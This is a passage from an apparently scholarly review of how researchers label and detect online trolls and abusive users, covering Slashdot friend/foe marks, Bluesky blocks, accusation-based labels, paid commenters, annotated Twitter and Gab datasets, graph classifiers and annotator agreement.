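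Some of the labels already come from machines. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) studied text posts in English and inferred from the long, irregular delays that people rather than software had made Bluesky's official labels. Singh and colleagues looked at every kind of post and found a mixture of human and automated labels. The service applied its "porn" label after a median of 7.1 seconds, which points to automation, and its "rude" label after 8.4 days. A model trained on the fast labels is therefore largely learning to reproduce another classifier's output.

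Having a human approve every ban, as the 2015 study suggests, gives some protection, but less if the moderator sees the score before reading the posts. A site could also have moderators review a random sample of users, regardless of score, to see how many rule-breakers the classifier misses. Leaving out the deletion features would reduce accuracy only slightly, judging by the fall from 0.82 to 0.79, but the community's grudges could still affect the score through other users' votes and reports.

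Two recent papers study how Reddit users behave after moderation. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) tries to predict the reactions of about 16,500 users after Reddit closed many communities in June 2020. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) follows users before and after 11.8 million moderation events between 2021 and 2025. Data on this scale could test much better whether harsh moderation makes people behave worse.

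### Friends and foes on Slashdot

On some sites, users label each other. In 2002, Slashdot, a technology news site with a long tradition of trolling, introduced the Zoo, a feature that let users mark others as friends or foes. Kunegis, Lommatzsch and Bauckhage (2017) collected 510,157 of these marks from 77,985 users for *The Slashdot Zoo*, which first appeared in 2009. About 24% were foe marks.

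Counting the foe marks each account receives finds trolls, but also people who are merely unpopular. A former editor of the site ranked fifth. Subtracting foe marks from friend marks gives a fairer score, but a troll can easily raise it by opening extra accounts and using them to mark the main one as a friend.

Kumar, Spezzano and Subrahmanian, in *Accurately Detecting Trolls in Slashdot Zoo via Decluttering*, tried in 2014 to make such scores harder to manipulate. Their method does not learn from labelled trolls, so it is not supervised learning, and they used labels only to check the results. It rests on the observation that many friend marks are mere courtesy. A troll befriends a stranger, the stranger returns the favour, and the troll now looks respectable. The algorithm therefore works in rounds:

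1. Compute a score for every user from the marks that the user has received.
2. Provisionally treat everyone at or above a threshold, usually zero, as normal.
3. Delete the uninformative marks between pairs of provisionally normal users.
4. Compute the scores again, and repeat until there is nothing left to delete.

Kumar and colleagues tried five rules for step 3. The best combination deletes both marks when two users have befriended each other, and deletes only the friend mark when one user has befriended the other but received a foe mark in return.

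In this invented example with five users, Tom and Uma are trolls. Each user's score is the number of friend marks they received minus the number of foe marks.

| User | Befriends | Marks as foe | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ben, Tom | nobody | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | Ann, Cara | Tom, Uma | 2 | 0 |
| Cara | nobody | Tom | 0 | 0 |
| Tom | Ann, Uma | Cara | 0 | −2 |
| Uma | Tom, Ben | nobody | 0 | −1 |

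In the first round, nobody has a negative score, so everyone counts as normal. Ben and Cara have marked Tom as a foe, but friend marks from Ann and Uma cancel these out. The algorithm deletes the mutual friendships between Ann and Ben, Ann and Tom, and Tom and Uma. It also deletes Uma's friend mark for Ben, because he had marked her as a foe. Tom's score then falls to −2 and Uma's to −1. The three users who still count as normal have no marks left that the rules would delete, so the algorithm stops.

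Plain subtraction makes the arithmetic easy, but it did badly on the real data. Signed eigenvector centrality, which weights each mark by the score of the person who gave it, worked. If that person's score is negative, their friend mark lowers the recipient's score and their foe mark raises it. Once Tom's score is negative, his foe mark against Cara raises her score.

Kumar and colleagues ran the algorithm on about 71,500 Slashdot users, 96 of whom were labelled "troll". The 96 users with the lowest scores included 51 of the labelled trolls. Without the deletions, the same centrality measure found seven. Negative Rank, the method that Kunegis and colleagues had found best, found 24, and plain subtraction never found more than ten. Average precision, which is higher when trolls are nearer the top of the list of suspects, was 51%, compared with 14% for Negative Rank and 15% for counting foe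 marks. Nearly all of the gain came from deleting mutual friendships, which was enough by itself to find 50 of the trolls.

These results are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers tried many combinations of scores and rules on the 96 trolls and reported the best result. They repeated the test on random parts of the network and got similar figures, but these parts contained mostly the same people.

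The labels are a bigger concern. All 96 came from a single Slashdot account called No More Trolls. Kumar and colleagues describe it as an administrative account, while Kunegis and colleagues say it existed to collect the names of trolls, so that anyone who befriended it could make those people's posts less visible. Whoever ran the account decided who was a troll and marked them as foes in the same network that the algorithm analyses. Kunegis and colleagues removed all of the account's marks before testing their methods, but Kumar and colleagues do not describe doing so. If the marks stayed in, every labelled troll had at least one foe mark from the labeller, which is a form of leakage.

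### Blocks on Bluesky

The closest modern equivalent to a foe mark is a block, which stops two accounts from interacting. Most platforms keep blocks private, but Bluesky makes them public, and three studies from 2026 use them to examine which accounts other people reject.

Being blocked is far too common to show that someone is a troll. Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026) found in *Open or Blocked Skies?* that 27.6% of Bluesky's 34 million users had at least one block against them, and that these users had written 90.2% of all posts. Half of the blocked users had only one block. The most-blocked account, with 78,655 blocks and about 9,500 followers, belonged to a journalist known for controversial writing about transgender issues. People would disagree about whether that journalist is a troll or a columnist with unpopular opinions, and the number of blocks cannot settle it.

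The most-blocked accounts are a more sensible target. Bono, Liu and colleagues, in *Self-Moderation in the Decentralized Era*, computed 86 features for 427,118 mostly English-speaking users and identified the heavily blocked ones with an AUC above 0.85 on balanced classes. The features and blocks came from the same three months, so they did not predict future blocks. To keep frequent posters from dominating, they repeated the analysis with blocks per post.

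Sokoto and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell blocked users from others, and it reached an F1 of 0.72. They warn that it risks reinforcing a bias against popular or visible accounts. Blocked users scored higher for toxicity, but they also posted ten times as much as unblocked users. The study's toxicity score for a user is the score of their most toxic post. If the comparison relies on this score, it is biased against frequent posters, as is the Reddit count of abusive accounts.

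In *Who's Blocking Whom?*, Galbiati, Bono and colleagues (2026) tried to predict blocks between users. In nearly all of their experiments, the best single predictor was the number of blocks the target had recently received. They point out that this could reflect harmful behaviour, but also visibility, controversy or coordinated exclusion. Only 5.2% of blocks came within a week after a follow, like, repost or reply between the two users. The other 94.8% may still be fair, since a person can read an offensive post without leaving any of these traces. But they are hard to use as evidence of harassment, because the records do not show what the blocked person did to the blocker.

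### Users whom others call trolls

An accusation at least makes the alleged offence clear. Mihaylov, Georgiev and Nakov (2015), in *Finding Opinion Manipulation Trolls in News Community Forums*, collected 1.9 million comments written between January 2013 and April 2015 on the website of the Bulgarian newspaper Dnevnik. They counted a user as an opinion manipulation troll if at least five different people had called them a troll. Users whom nobody had accused were the controls. Among users with at least 100 comments, this gave 317 trolls and 964 controls.

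A support vector machine distinguished the groups with 94.4% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for labeling everyone normal. The most useful features concerned replies and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes, while the time of posting hardly mattered.

Leaving out the doubtful cases made the task easier. Another 228 users had three or four accusers and counted as neither trolls nor controls. When Mihaylov and colleagues lowered the threshold to three accusers, accuracy fell to 85.5%. A system in real use would also have to classify these users and everyone with only one or two accusers.

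Exposure probably explains part of the result. Someone who writes 5,000 comments meets more potential accusers than someone who writes 100. A classifier using only raw totals, such as the number of downvotes a user had ever received, reached 93.2% accuracy. Adding these totals to features that corrected for activity raised accuracy from 90.6% to 94.4%. The researchers write that more information helps to predict whether a user "will be seen as a troll by other users", which is an accurate description of the classifier's task.

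Many of the accusations were also political. One of the words Mihaylov and colleagues counted was "murzilka", the name of a Soviet children's magazine and its mascot. Pro-Western commenters used it for people they took to be pro-Russian manipulators. They mistakenly believed it was Russian slang for a troll. A sincere supporter of Russia who commented often could easily collect five such accusations. The researchers called their approach "much of a witch hunt" and said the data needed checking by hand.

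### Do accused trolls resemble paid ones?

A leak made it possible to check some of the labels. The Bulgarian news outlet Bivol published "reputation management" contracts and alleged that they showed the ruling Socialist party was paying for comments. One contract provided for 250 comments a month from invented users with varied profiles and different internet addresses. The documents identified 15 paid accounts on Dnevnik's site.

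In work that dates from 2015, Mihaylov, Koychev and colleagues (*Exposing Paid Opinion Manipulation Trolls*, 2021) trained a classifier on 314 users accused by others of being trolls and 314 controls. Only four of their 15 paid trolls had written at least 100 comments, so they tested the classifier on those four and four normal users. It caught three of the four paid trolls and flagged none of the normal users.

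That is encouraging, but with only eight accounts, classifying one differently would change the accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. The researchers urge caution for the same reason. They also suggest that paid trolls may resemble moderately accused users more than heavily accused ones, because the classifier was most accurate on them when the threshold was four or five accusers. That difference is a single account. Most of the paid accounts with fewer than 40 comments went undetected.

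The researchers also compared average profiles, using the most active users in each group.

| | Accused trolls | Paid trolls | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days with a comment | 52% | 15% | 36% |
| Comments per active day | About twice the controls' | About twice the controls' | Lowest |
| Downvoted comments | Many | Most | Fewest |
| Usual posting time | Mostly outside working hours | Working days and hours | Mostly outside working hours |

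Accused trolls also replied to other people more than the controls did, while paid trolls tended to avoid personal quarrels. Both groups were unpopular and posted heavily in bursts, but they differed as one would expect enthusiasts and employees to differ. In the small test, the day of the week alone was enough to identify all four paid trolls, with one false alarm, whereas timing had been almost irrelevant for finding accused users.

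In *Hunting for Troll Comments in News Community Forums*, Mihaylov and Nakov (2019) had more data because they looked at individual comments. They took 650 comments from the leaked documents and 578 comments that had drawn an accusation, and matched each with a comment from the same discussion by a user nobody had accused. Accuracy was about 81% for the paid comments and 78% for the accused ones. Mihaylov and Nakov conclude that the two kinds of comments are very similar.

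Equal accuracy is weak support for this, because Mihaylov and Nakov trained a separate classifier for each kind of comment, and two classifiers can be equally accurate even if the two kinds have little in common. The most useful features also differed. For the accused comments, a few facts about timing and position in the discussion gave 81% accuracy, better than all the features together, probably because most of these comments were replies. For the paid comments, the same facts gave only 73%, and vocabulary helped more. Mihaylov and Nakov suggest this is because paid trolls have to repeat set talking points. The classifier may instead have learned to recognise individual writers, since the 650 comments came from only a few accounts and the paper does not mention keeping each account's comments together when dividing the data.

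Two annotators checked the 578 accusations and agreed well, with an agreement score of 0.82. But they checked only whether each reply was an accusation, not whether the accusation was true.

*The dark side of news community forums*, a later journal article by Mihaylov, Mihaylova and colleagues (2018), proposes using the method to point moderators and investigative journalists to suspicious users. That seems a reasonable use. The evidence supports using accusations to find disliked, very active commenters, some of whom may be paid, but it does not show that most accused users are paid.

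### False accusations in bulk

If accusations can get a user labelled a troll, trolls have a reason to accuse others. Mihaylov and colleagues admit that some trolls may have accused innocent users. A threshold of five accusers gives little protection against an organised group, and Mihaylov and Nakov mention software that lets one person run several accounts as if they belonged to different people. The paid trolls the researchers wanted to find were therefore well placed to supply five accusers against an opponent.

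Kumar and colleagues list this tactic among the attacks on Slashdot's scores and call it "camouflage behind judgements". Malicious users mark good users as foes, which lowers the good users' scores and makes the malicious users look better by comparison. In the five-user example, Tom could open two new accounts and have both mark Cara as a foe. Plain subtraction would then give her −2, the same as Tom. Signed eigenvector centrality can resist the attack because it reverses the effect of marks from users who already have negative scores. Attackers who have kept a good reputation can still do damage.

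Shared blocklists can apply one person's judgement to many users. On Bluesky, anyone can publish a list of accounts, and subscribers automatically block every account on it, including any the owner adds later. "Trolls" is among the most common words in the lists' descriptions. According to Sokoto and colleagues, the 100 most popular lists belong to just 79 people and account for 66.3% of subscribers. The largest has 379,036 subscribers, so a single malicious or careless entry would hide an account from all of them. Users have reported being listed by mistake, and 31.7% of listed accounts have never posted anything, although some of these may be bots that only follow people.

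None of these studies measured how often people make false accusations, so the size of the problem is unknown. A detector could ignore accusers who have had no contact with the accused, but on Bluesky that would discard about 95% of blocks. It could also give less weight to accusers who always act together, at the risk of dismissing real victims who have discussed the same harasser with each other.

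*Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (2025) uses reports more cautiously. It includes the reports filed against a player in the last 24 hours among its predictors of toxic behaviour, and uses such predictors to decide what to monitor. The evidence then comes from the player's conduct in the match, so a false report would at worst draw extra attention to an innocent player. But players who attract many reports will still have more of their offences noticed than equally abusive players whom nobody reports, so a classifier trained on the detected offences would still learn partly from who gets reported.

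## Accounts that paid annotators judge abusive

Moderators and fellow users often know the people they judge, so old quarrels can affect the labels. Researchers can avoid this by paying strangers to read an account's posts and say whether its owner is abusive. But these annotators can only read a few thousand accounts, and a random sample of that size would contain very few abusive ones. Researchers therefore have to guess where abusive people gather before labelling any accounts, and then decide how much of each account to show the annotators. In four studies from 2017 to 2021, researchers made these choices in different ways. Their classifiers are old, but anyone who labels accounts by reading them still faces the same choices.

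### Bullies and aggressors around #GamerGate

Chatzakou and colleagues collected tweets between June and August 2016, starting from the hashtag #GamerGate. Gamergate began as a dispute about alleged misconduct in video game journalism and grew into a wider fight over sexism, in which some people threatened others with rape and murder. The researchers listed the 308 other hashtags that appeared in the same tweets as #GamerGate, then gathered 650,000 tweets containing any of the 309 and a million random tweets for comparison. Searching for these hashtags turns up a lot of abuse, but people on both sides of the dispute used them, including many who attacked nobody.

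The researchers removed apparent spammers and anyone who had tweeted fewer than five times. They then grouped each user's tweets into sessions in which consecutive tweets were at most eight hours apart. Some sessions had more than a thousand tweets, so the researchers split them into batches of 5 to 10, the size that produced the most agreement among readers in trial runs. They took equal numbers of batches from the hashtag collection and the random one.

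The annotators were workers on CrowdFlower, a marketplace for small online tasks. Five of them read each batch of tweets, along with the user's profile description, and the majority decided whether the user was normal, a spammer, an aggressor or a bully. The instructions defined an aggressor as someone who posts at least one negative tweet or retweet with the intent to harm or insult someone. A bully does so at least twice, repeatedly and on the same topic, to people who may not be able to defend themselves easily.

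Both definitions depend on intent, which workers had to infer. The definition of a bully also depends on the victim, and workers may learn very little about the victim from a handful of the attacker's tweets. A bully who sends one insult a week could look like an aggressor in one batch and a normal user in the next.

Workers labelled 1,303 batches. They judged 60.3% of the users normal and 31.8% spammers, but only 4.5% (about 59) bullies and 3.4% (about 44) aggressors.

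The researchers computed 30 features for each user, with ten about the account and its activity, nine about the text and eleven about the network. Before training, they dropped 12 features that did little to separate the classes. The discarded features included the scores for swearing, hate words and emotions, and the numerical representation of what the tweets meant. The remaining text features were sentiment and simple counts, such as the number of hashtags, links and capital letters. The most informative features were the number of accounts a user followed, the number of followers, the ratio between the two, and the time between tweets. Bullies had fewer connections than normal users and tweeted in quicker succession.

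A classifier built on such features can detect abusive users only if their position in the network or their rhythm of activity is distinctive. If most of the abusive accounts came from the Gamergate hashtag collection, the classifier may also have succeeded partly by detecting people who joined that dispute, since users in that collection had more followers and used more hashtags than those in the random one.

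### High averages, few aggressors found

The best-known results come from a version of the test without the accounts that workers had labelled as spammers. A random forest then produced these scores:

| | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullies | 55.5% | 60.9% | 0.912 |
| Aggressors | 30.4% | 11.4% | 0.812 |
| Normal users | 95.1% | 97.6% | 0.911 |
| Weighted average | 89.9% | 91.7% | 0.907 |

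The average is high because it weights each class by its size, and nearly everyone left in the data was normal. The published shares show how nearly:

60.3 / (60.3 + 4.5 + 3.4) = 88.4%

A program that always answered "normal" would be right 88.4% of the time but would find no bullies or aggressors. The random forest's accuracy was 91.1%, which is 2.7 percentage points higher. Its average recall falls from 91.7% to 56.6% when the three classes count equally, while always answering "normal" would score 33.3%.

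Recall of 11.4% means the classifier identified about five of the 44 aggressors. It probably mislabeled some of the others as bullies, so a moderator who reviewed everyone flagged as either would find a few more. The AUC for aggressors is much better than the recall because AUC measures ranking. Most aggressors scored higher than most other users, but few scored high enough for the classifier to choose that label.

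A platform would not have workers' labels to help it remove spammers first. When spammers were left in the data, recall for bullies fell to 43.2% and overall accuracy to 73.5%.

Chatzakou and colleagues also tried to improve detection of the rare classes by adding synthetic bullies and aggressors to the training data and removing some normal users. Recall rose to 66.7% for bullies and 40% for aggressors, but this was a single test on a tenth of the accounts. The published percentages are consistent with the classifier finding four of six bullies and two of five aggressors. If so, detecting one more or one fewer aggressor would have changed recall for that class by 20 points.

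### Sampling by diffusion

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to find hateful users on Twitter without searching for slurs, which was then the usual method. Such a search misses hateful remarks that contain no offensive word, like "Who convinced Muslim girls they were pretty?", and code words such as "skypes", which some users wrote to mean Jews. A classifier trained on the results could also score well simply by learning the search terms. Random sampling would have avoided these problems, but the annotators would have spent nearly all their time on harmless accounts.

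The researchers' compromise was to use a word list only as a starting point. They first collected 100,386 users by following retweets from one account to another, with occasional jumps. Then they marked everyone who had used any of 23 terms that rarely appear outside hate speech, such as "holohoax" and "white genocide". Each marked user received a starting value, called a belief, of 1, and everyone else received 0. The beliefs then spread through the retweet network according to this rule:

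new belief = (own belief + beliefs of everyone the user retweeted) / (1 + number of people retweeted)

In matrix form this is p(t) = T p(t−1), where p(t) lists all users' beliefs after round t, and each row of T gives equal weight to one user and to everyone that user retweeted. An invented network of six people shows the effect.

| User | Used a listed term | Retweeted | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
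|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Yes | nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eve | No | Dan | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Finn | No | Eve | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gita | Yes | Hal, Ida | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Hal | No | nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ida | No | nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second round, for example, Eve's belief is the average of her own 0.50 and Dan's 1. In a well-connected network, many rounds would push everyone's belief towards the same value, so the researchers stopped after two. They divided the users into four groups, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and randomly selected up to 1,500 users from each.

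Eve never used a listed term, so a search for those terms would have missed her, but she ends up in the top group with Dan. Gita might be a historian who wrote "holohoax" while debunking it, and she falls into the bottom group because of the people she retweets. The belief only determines who is likely to be selected for reading, and the annotators still have to decide whether Eve is hateful.

The annotators, also from CrowdFlower, saw each user's whole profile. The researchers asked them whether the account endorsed content that humiliated or insulted people for their gender, religion or race, or supported the narratives of hate groups, such as Holocaust denial. Three people judged each account, or up to five if they disagreed. The annotators labelled 544 of the 4,972 accounts hateful.

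On these labels, GraphSAGE, which uses the graph, reached an AUC of 95% and an F1 of 67%, compared with 88% and 52% for gradient boosting. Adding activity and centrality features to the text features did not improve gradient boosting. Information about the accounts connected to an account therefore helped much more than its own activity or its position in the network.

### Hateful people or their associates?

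The graph may help because hateful people gather together, or because the data make connections look more important than they are. Ribeiro and colleagues calculate that a hateful user was 71 times more likely to retweet another hateful user than expected from the number of hateful users in the network. That figure is probably too high, because annotators had read only about 5% of the accounts. If even 2% of all accounts were hateful, the true ratio could not exceed 50.

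The labels also partly depended on the connections between accounts. Annotators had to judge what an account endorsed, and the tweets they could read included retweets. Someone who often retweeted white supremacists could be labeled "hateful" for those retweets, which GraphSAGE then used as links. In a second test, the graph helped predict which accounts Twitter later suspended, so the annotators' use of retweets cannot fully explain why the graph helped.

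*You too Brutus! Trapping Hateful Users in Social Media* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence about the role of connections. The researchers reused the Twitter labels and added a new set from Gab, a loosely moderated social network similar to Twitter. To choose the Gab accounts, they ran a similar diffusion process from 2,769 users who had each written at least ten posts containing slurs. They sorted users into low, medium and high tiers and drew 300 from each. Two PhD students with experience of labelling hate speech read all of each user's posts, without seeing the user's name or followers. After the researchers dropped the users on whom the students disagreed, 423 hateful and 375 non-hateful users remained.

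Their best classifier, AGNN, resembles GraphSAGE but learns to give some neighbours more weight than others. For comparison, they tested classifiers that used only the text or only the connections between accounts. DeepWalk, which uses only the connections, follows random paths from account to account and gives similar numerical descriptions to accounts that often appear close together on those paths. The table gives each classifier's macro-F1 after training on 80% of the labelled accounts.

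| Information used | Gab | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (doc2vec) | 0.781 | 0.758 |
| Connections only (DeepWalk) | 0.734 | 0.779 |
| Text and connections (AGNN) | 0.833 | 0.787 |

On Twitter, a classifier that used only the connections between accounts did slightly better than one that used their posts, and adding the posts to the connections hardly helped. Posts mattered more on Gab. This is consistent with the labelling, since annotators could see retweets on Twitter but couldn't see who followed whom on Gab.

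Das and colleagues also ran an experiment on Gab to separate the influence of users' text from that of their connections. They replaced the text features of hateful test users with the average for non-hateful users and left the connections unchanged. The classifier still identified 51% of the hateful users it had originally caught. When they gave non-hateful users the average text features of hateful ones, it still recognized only 7% of those it had correctly classified as non-hateful. This suggests that hateful text was usually enough to get a user flagged despite ordinary connections, while hateful connections alone were enough up to half the time. These figures are only a rough guide because the averaged text features don't represent any real person's writing.

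Half is still a lot if the flag leads to a penalty. A journalist who follows extremists to report on them, or a woman who follows her radicalised brother, could have the same connections as someone who shares extremist views. The risk is higher where the links are follows, as on Gab, than where they are retweets, because people usually retweet only what they endorse.

The sampling also exaggerates the value of connections. Of the labelled Gab users, 258 out of 287 in the high tier were hateful, compared with 108 out of 237 in the medium tier and 57 out of 274 in the low tier. Labelling everyone in the high tier hateful and everyone else normal would give a macro-F1 of 0.75, not far behind the trained classifiers. But users in the high tier were in the data because of their connections to people who posted slurs. Among randomly chosen users, far more would probably fall between the extremes,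 where connections reveal less. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2021), in *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection*, similarly warn that if researchers collect only the abusive comments of users who are close together in the network, homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect, will appear to be a better guide to abuse than it is.

Graph methods also miss people who abuse others without belonging to an abusive group. Das and colleagues looked at up to 20 users whom the text classifier judged correctly and AGNN got wrong. On average, six of the ten neighbours that most influenced AGNN's prediction were not hateful. In the opposite cases, where only AGNN was right, seven of the ten were hateful, and only 2% of the user's own posts contained slurs. The graph therefore helps to find members of hateful groups who rarely use slurs, but it is much less useful for finding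 a man who threatens his former partner and otherwise talks to friends about football.

Mishra and colleagues would prefer platforms to use information about people to judge their comments, not to label the people themselves abusive. They argue that penalising the person could keep someone with an abusive past out of even a conversation meant to repair the harm. Their experience also suggests that connections need checking against content. An early version of their comment classifier used only the follower network and made some faulty generalisations. Adding users' tweets to the network improved performance, mainly by raising precision. They also point out that people who notice that a classifier is biased against a community can exploit the bias by reporting that community's harmless comments.

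The evidence supports using a graph to decide which accounts a person should read first. It is much weaker grounds for a penalty, because the classifier can give the same score to someone who writes hateful posts and someone who only knows people who do.

### Why 95.5% accuracy was easier to reach

TrollPacifier, the Twitter system built by Fornacciari and colleagues, has the highest accuracy of the four, at 95.5%, but its labels made the task easier. To confirm a complaint, the judges looked at the accused person's conduct in long discussions where others had repeatedly called them a troll. An account therefore counted as a troll only if its accusers and the judges agreed. The final data included only 500 of the 3,000 accused users as trolls and probably left out most of the doubtful cases.

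If all 500 normal accounts came from the control group and none from the accused users, the classifier never had to distinguish trolls from wrongly accused users, a distinction moderators must make when they handle complaints.

The way the judges selected accounts also affected the features. The most informative feature was the number of users an account mentioned, and the number of replies to the account was also among the top ten. The chosen accounts would have had many mentions and replies in any case, because the judges had looked for trolls in long arguments. This weakens Fornacciari and colleagues' conclusion that trolls tend to get into long arguments. A troll who leaves one cruel remark in each of a hundred conversations might look quite different.

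### Newer labels and newer questions

Das and colleagues complain that labelling a user is extremely tedious because somebody has to read most of that user's posts. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now read them cheaply. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how hate speech spreads through reposts, used GPT-4o-mini to read each user's profile text and up to 30 recent posts, then label the user's community, opinion on the topic, type of account and past engagement with hateful content.

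Thirty posts may be too few to reveal occasional abuse. If one in 100 of a user's posts is hateful and these posts are spread at random, a sample of 30 has about a 74% chance of containing none of them. The chance is 90% for ten tweets, the largest batch that workers saw in the Gamergate study, and 13% for the 200 tweets that Ribeiro and colleagues collected per user. Researchers could use larger samples, since language models could easily process 200 posts or more.

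Language models can also extend a small set of human labels. In *Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026), a study of troll comments in Korea, three of the researchers labelled 1,500 comments and kept the 1,452 on which a majority agreed. They trained a GPT model on 400 of these, tested it on most of the rest, and then used it to label more comments. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tests GPT-5.1 as a hate speech detector with no training examples, alongside older classifiers built for particular languages. Both studies label text, so someone still has to decide how many hateful messages make a hateful account.

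*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) describes an experiment with Nigerian social media users who had spread ethnic hatred. To find them, the researchers used a language model trained on Nigerian posts to score each post for hate from 0 to 1. They selected users who had posted, reposted or liked at least two posts that scored above 0.9 and appeared to target an ethnic group. When the researchers checked 50 of these users by hand, about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate, though with so small a sample the true share could be from about 67% to 89%. That may be accurate enough for choosing who sees a celebrity's message, but it would be a poor basis for bans, since roughly one in five of the selected users might not deserve one.

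Other studies use the scores without calling anyone a troll. *The Radicalization Pipeline* (2026), on misogyny on Reddit, measures toxicity with Perspective and explicit hate speech with HateBERT, a language model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* scores every comment with Detoxify, a program similar to Perspective, and combines the scores for each user. Automated scoring avoids the cost of annotators and the disagreements among them. But any consistent mistake by the program, such as treating a dialect as rude, will affect every user who writes that way, with no second reader to catch it.

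Platforms have also begun to publish labels for whole accounts. Bluesky users can report an account to a labelling service, which may mark it "intolerant" or hide it. Researchers can collect these labels for free, but the labels do not always concern abuse. According to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Bluesky's service for Turkey had issued 31 labels, 25 of which hid entire accounts. Bluesky runs such national services to comply with local authorities' demands, so an account may be hidden only because the government dislikes its owner.

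Newer research also gives more weight to interactions between people. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media*, survey attempts to identify each person's role in an incident: bully, victim, bully's assistant, victim's defender or bystander. Identifying roles could help with one of the hardest cases, the victim who retaliates, because the classifier can take into account who replied to whom. It could also help to find pile-ons in which each message looks harmless on its own. But few public datasets label these roles, which are often ambiguous and change as a quarrel develops. Huang and colleagues see language models as aids for human moderators. They warn that the models' answers vary with the wording of the prompt and that the models handle relationships between users poorly, so they recommend combining the models with graphs.

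Someone who harasses people in private messages may have a public profile that shows no abuse, and neither annotators nor a classifier could then identify the harasser from the profile alone. For *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), annotators read Instagram messages together with the surrounding conversation and labelled 41 of 7,528 as harassment.

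*Predictively Combatting Toxicity in Health-related Online Discussions through Machine Learning* (2025) predicts whether a given user's comments will be toxic in a given Reddit community, rather than labelling the person. The same user can therefore be a risk in a forum about vaccines but not in one about gardening, which fits the evidence that surroundings influence trolling. A platform could warn the user or add moderation only in the forum where toxicity is predicted.

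Graph methods may become less effective if language models come to run many of the abusive accounts. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examines a social network whose members are all AI agents. It counts an agent as toxic if it shared at least one post with a toxicity score above 0.5, and finds 9,813 such agents. Toxic and non-toxic agents were less separated than toxic and non-toxic people in a human network used for comparison. If such agents behaved the same way among people, their connections would be less useful to a classifier, which would have to rely more on what they wrote.

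## How far annotators agree, and whether different labels pick the same accounts

Two people who read the same account often disagree about whether it is a troll. Researchers usually report the percentage of accounts on which their annotators agreed, but this is misleading when trolls are rare, because two annotators who labelled every account normal without reading them would agree every time.

### Agreement beyond chance

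Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. Suppose annotators A and B each judge the same 100 accounts.

| | B says troll | B says normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says troll | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A says normal | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 accounts. Each of them calls 10% of the accounts trolls, so if they handed out their labels at random, both would say "troll" for 1% of accounts (0.10 × 0.10) and both would say "normal" for 81% (0.90 × 0.90). Chance alone would therefore give 82% agreement. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

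kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The value is low here because the two annotators agreed on only five of the 15 accounts that either of them called a troll. If half the accounts had been trolls, with 45 called trolls by both annotators and 45 by neither, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

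Chatzakou and colleagues report an agreement of 0.54 for their Gamergate accounts, which is moderate by the usual convention. They also gave each worker a control case, a batch of tweets that the researchers had already labelled. Workers answered correctly 83.8% of the time for spammers, 61.3% for aggressors and 53.6% for bullies. There were only three control batches, so the figure for bullies probably comes from a single account, which may have been unusually hard to label.

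The study took the majority answer of five workers, which helps a lot when individual workers are accurate. If workers make mistakes independently, at least three of the five will recognise a spammer like the one in the control case 97% of the time. They will recognise the bully only 57% of the time, which is hardly better than asking one worker.

In the 2015 study of bans, Cheng and colleagues had three workers rate how appropriate each of 6,000 posts was. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure like kappa that can also handle ratings on a scale, was only 0.39. The average rating was still lower for posts that moderators had deleted (2.4 out of 5) than for the rest (3.0).

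*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) reports even lower agreement. Its 56 participants each judged 20 tweets, and some of them were shown Twitter's definition of hateful conduct while the others were not. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29. Individuals disagreed about what counted as hate speech, but the share who applied that label to a given tweet was very similar in the two groups (correlation 0.90), so the groups ranked the tweets in nearly the same order.

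### Small errors and rare trolls

Even careful annotators produce bad labels when they are looking for something rare. Suppose that 2% of accounts are trolls, and that annotators catch 80% of them and mislabel only 2% of everyone else. Among 10,000 accounts, they will correctly label 160 of the 200 trolls, but they will also call 196 of the 9,800 normal users trolls. The share of "troll" labels that are right is therefore:

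160 / (160 + 196) = 45%

These annotators are right about 97.6% of all accounts. If two of them worked independently, they would agree on 95.5% of accounts but have a kappa of only 0.35.

Such labels would also make a good classifier score poorly. One that flagged exactly the 200 real trolls would have a precision of 80% and a recall of 45% against these labels, for an F1 of 0.58. The 40 trolls that the annotators overlooked would count as false alarms, and the 196 innocent users they labeled as trolls would count as missed trolls.

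Searching for accounts where abuse is common reduces the share of false labels. If annotators caught 80% of trolls and wrongly flagged 2% of other accounts, 83% of the accounts they called trolls would be trolls in a sample where trolls made up 11%, about the share that Ribeiro and colleagues found. Abuse is much rarer in random samples. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets representative of a full day on Twitter, and only 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, annotators with the same error rates would wrongly flag almost nine tweets for every one they flagged correctly.

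Voting can correct many of these errors. If three annotators with the error rates above vote on each account and make mistakes independently, 94% of the accounts they label "troll" will be trolls. But if half of the wrong "troll" labels go to normal accounts that every annotator mislabels, perhaps because the owners write in a dialect the annotators misread, the figure falls to 64%. Adding more annotators of the same kind will not correct the labels on those accounts.

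### Why annotators disagree

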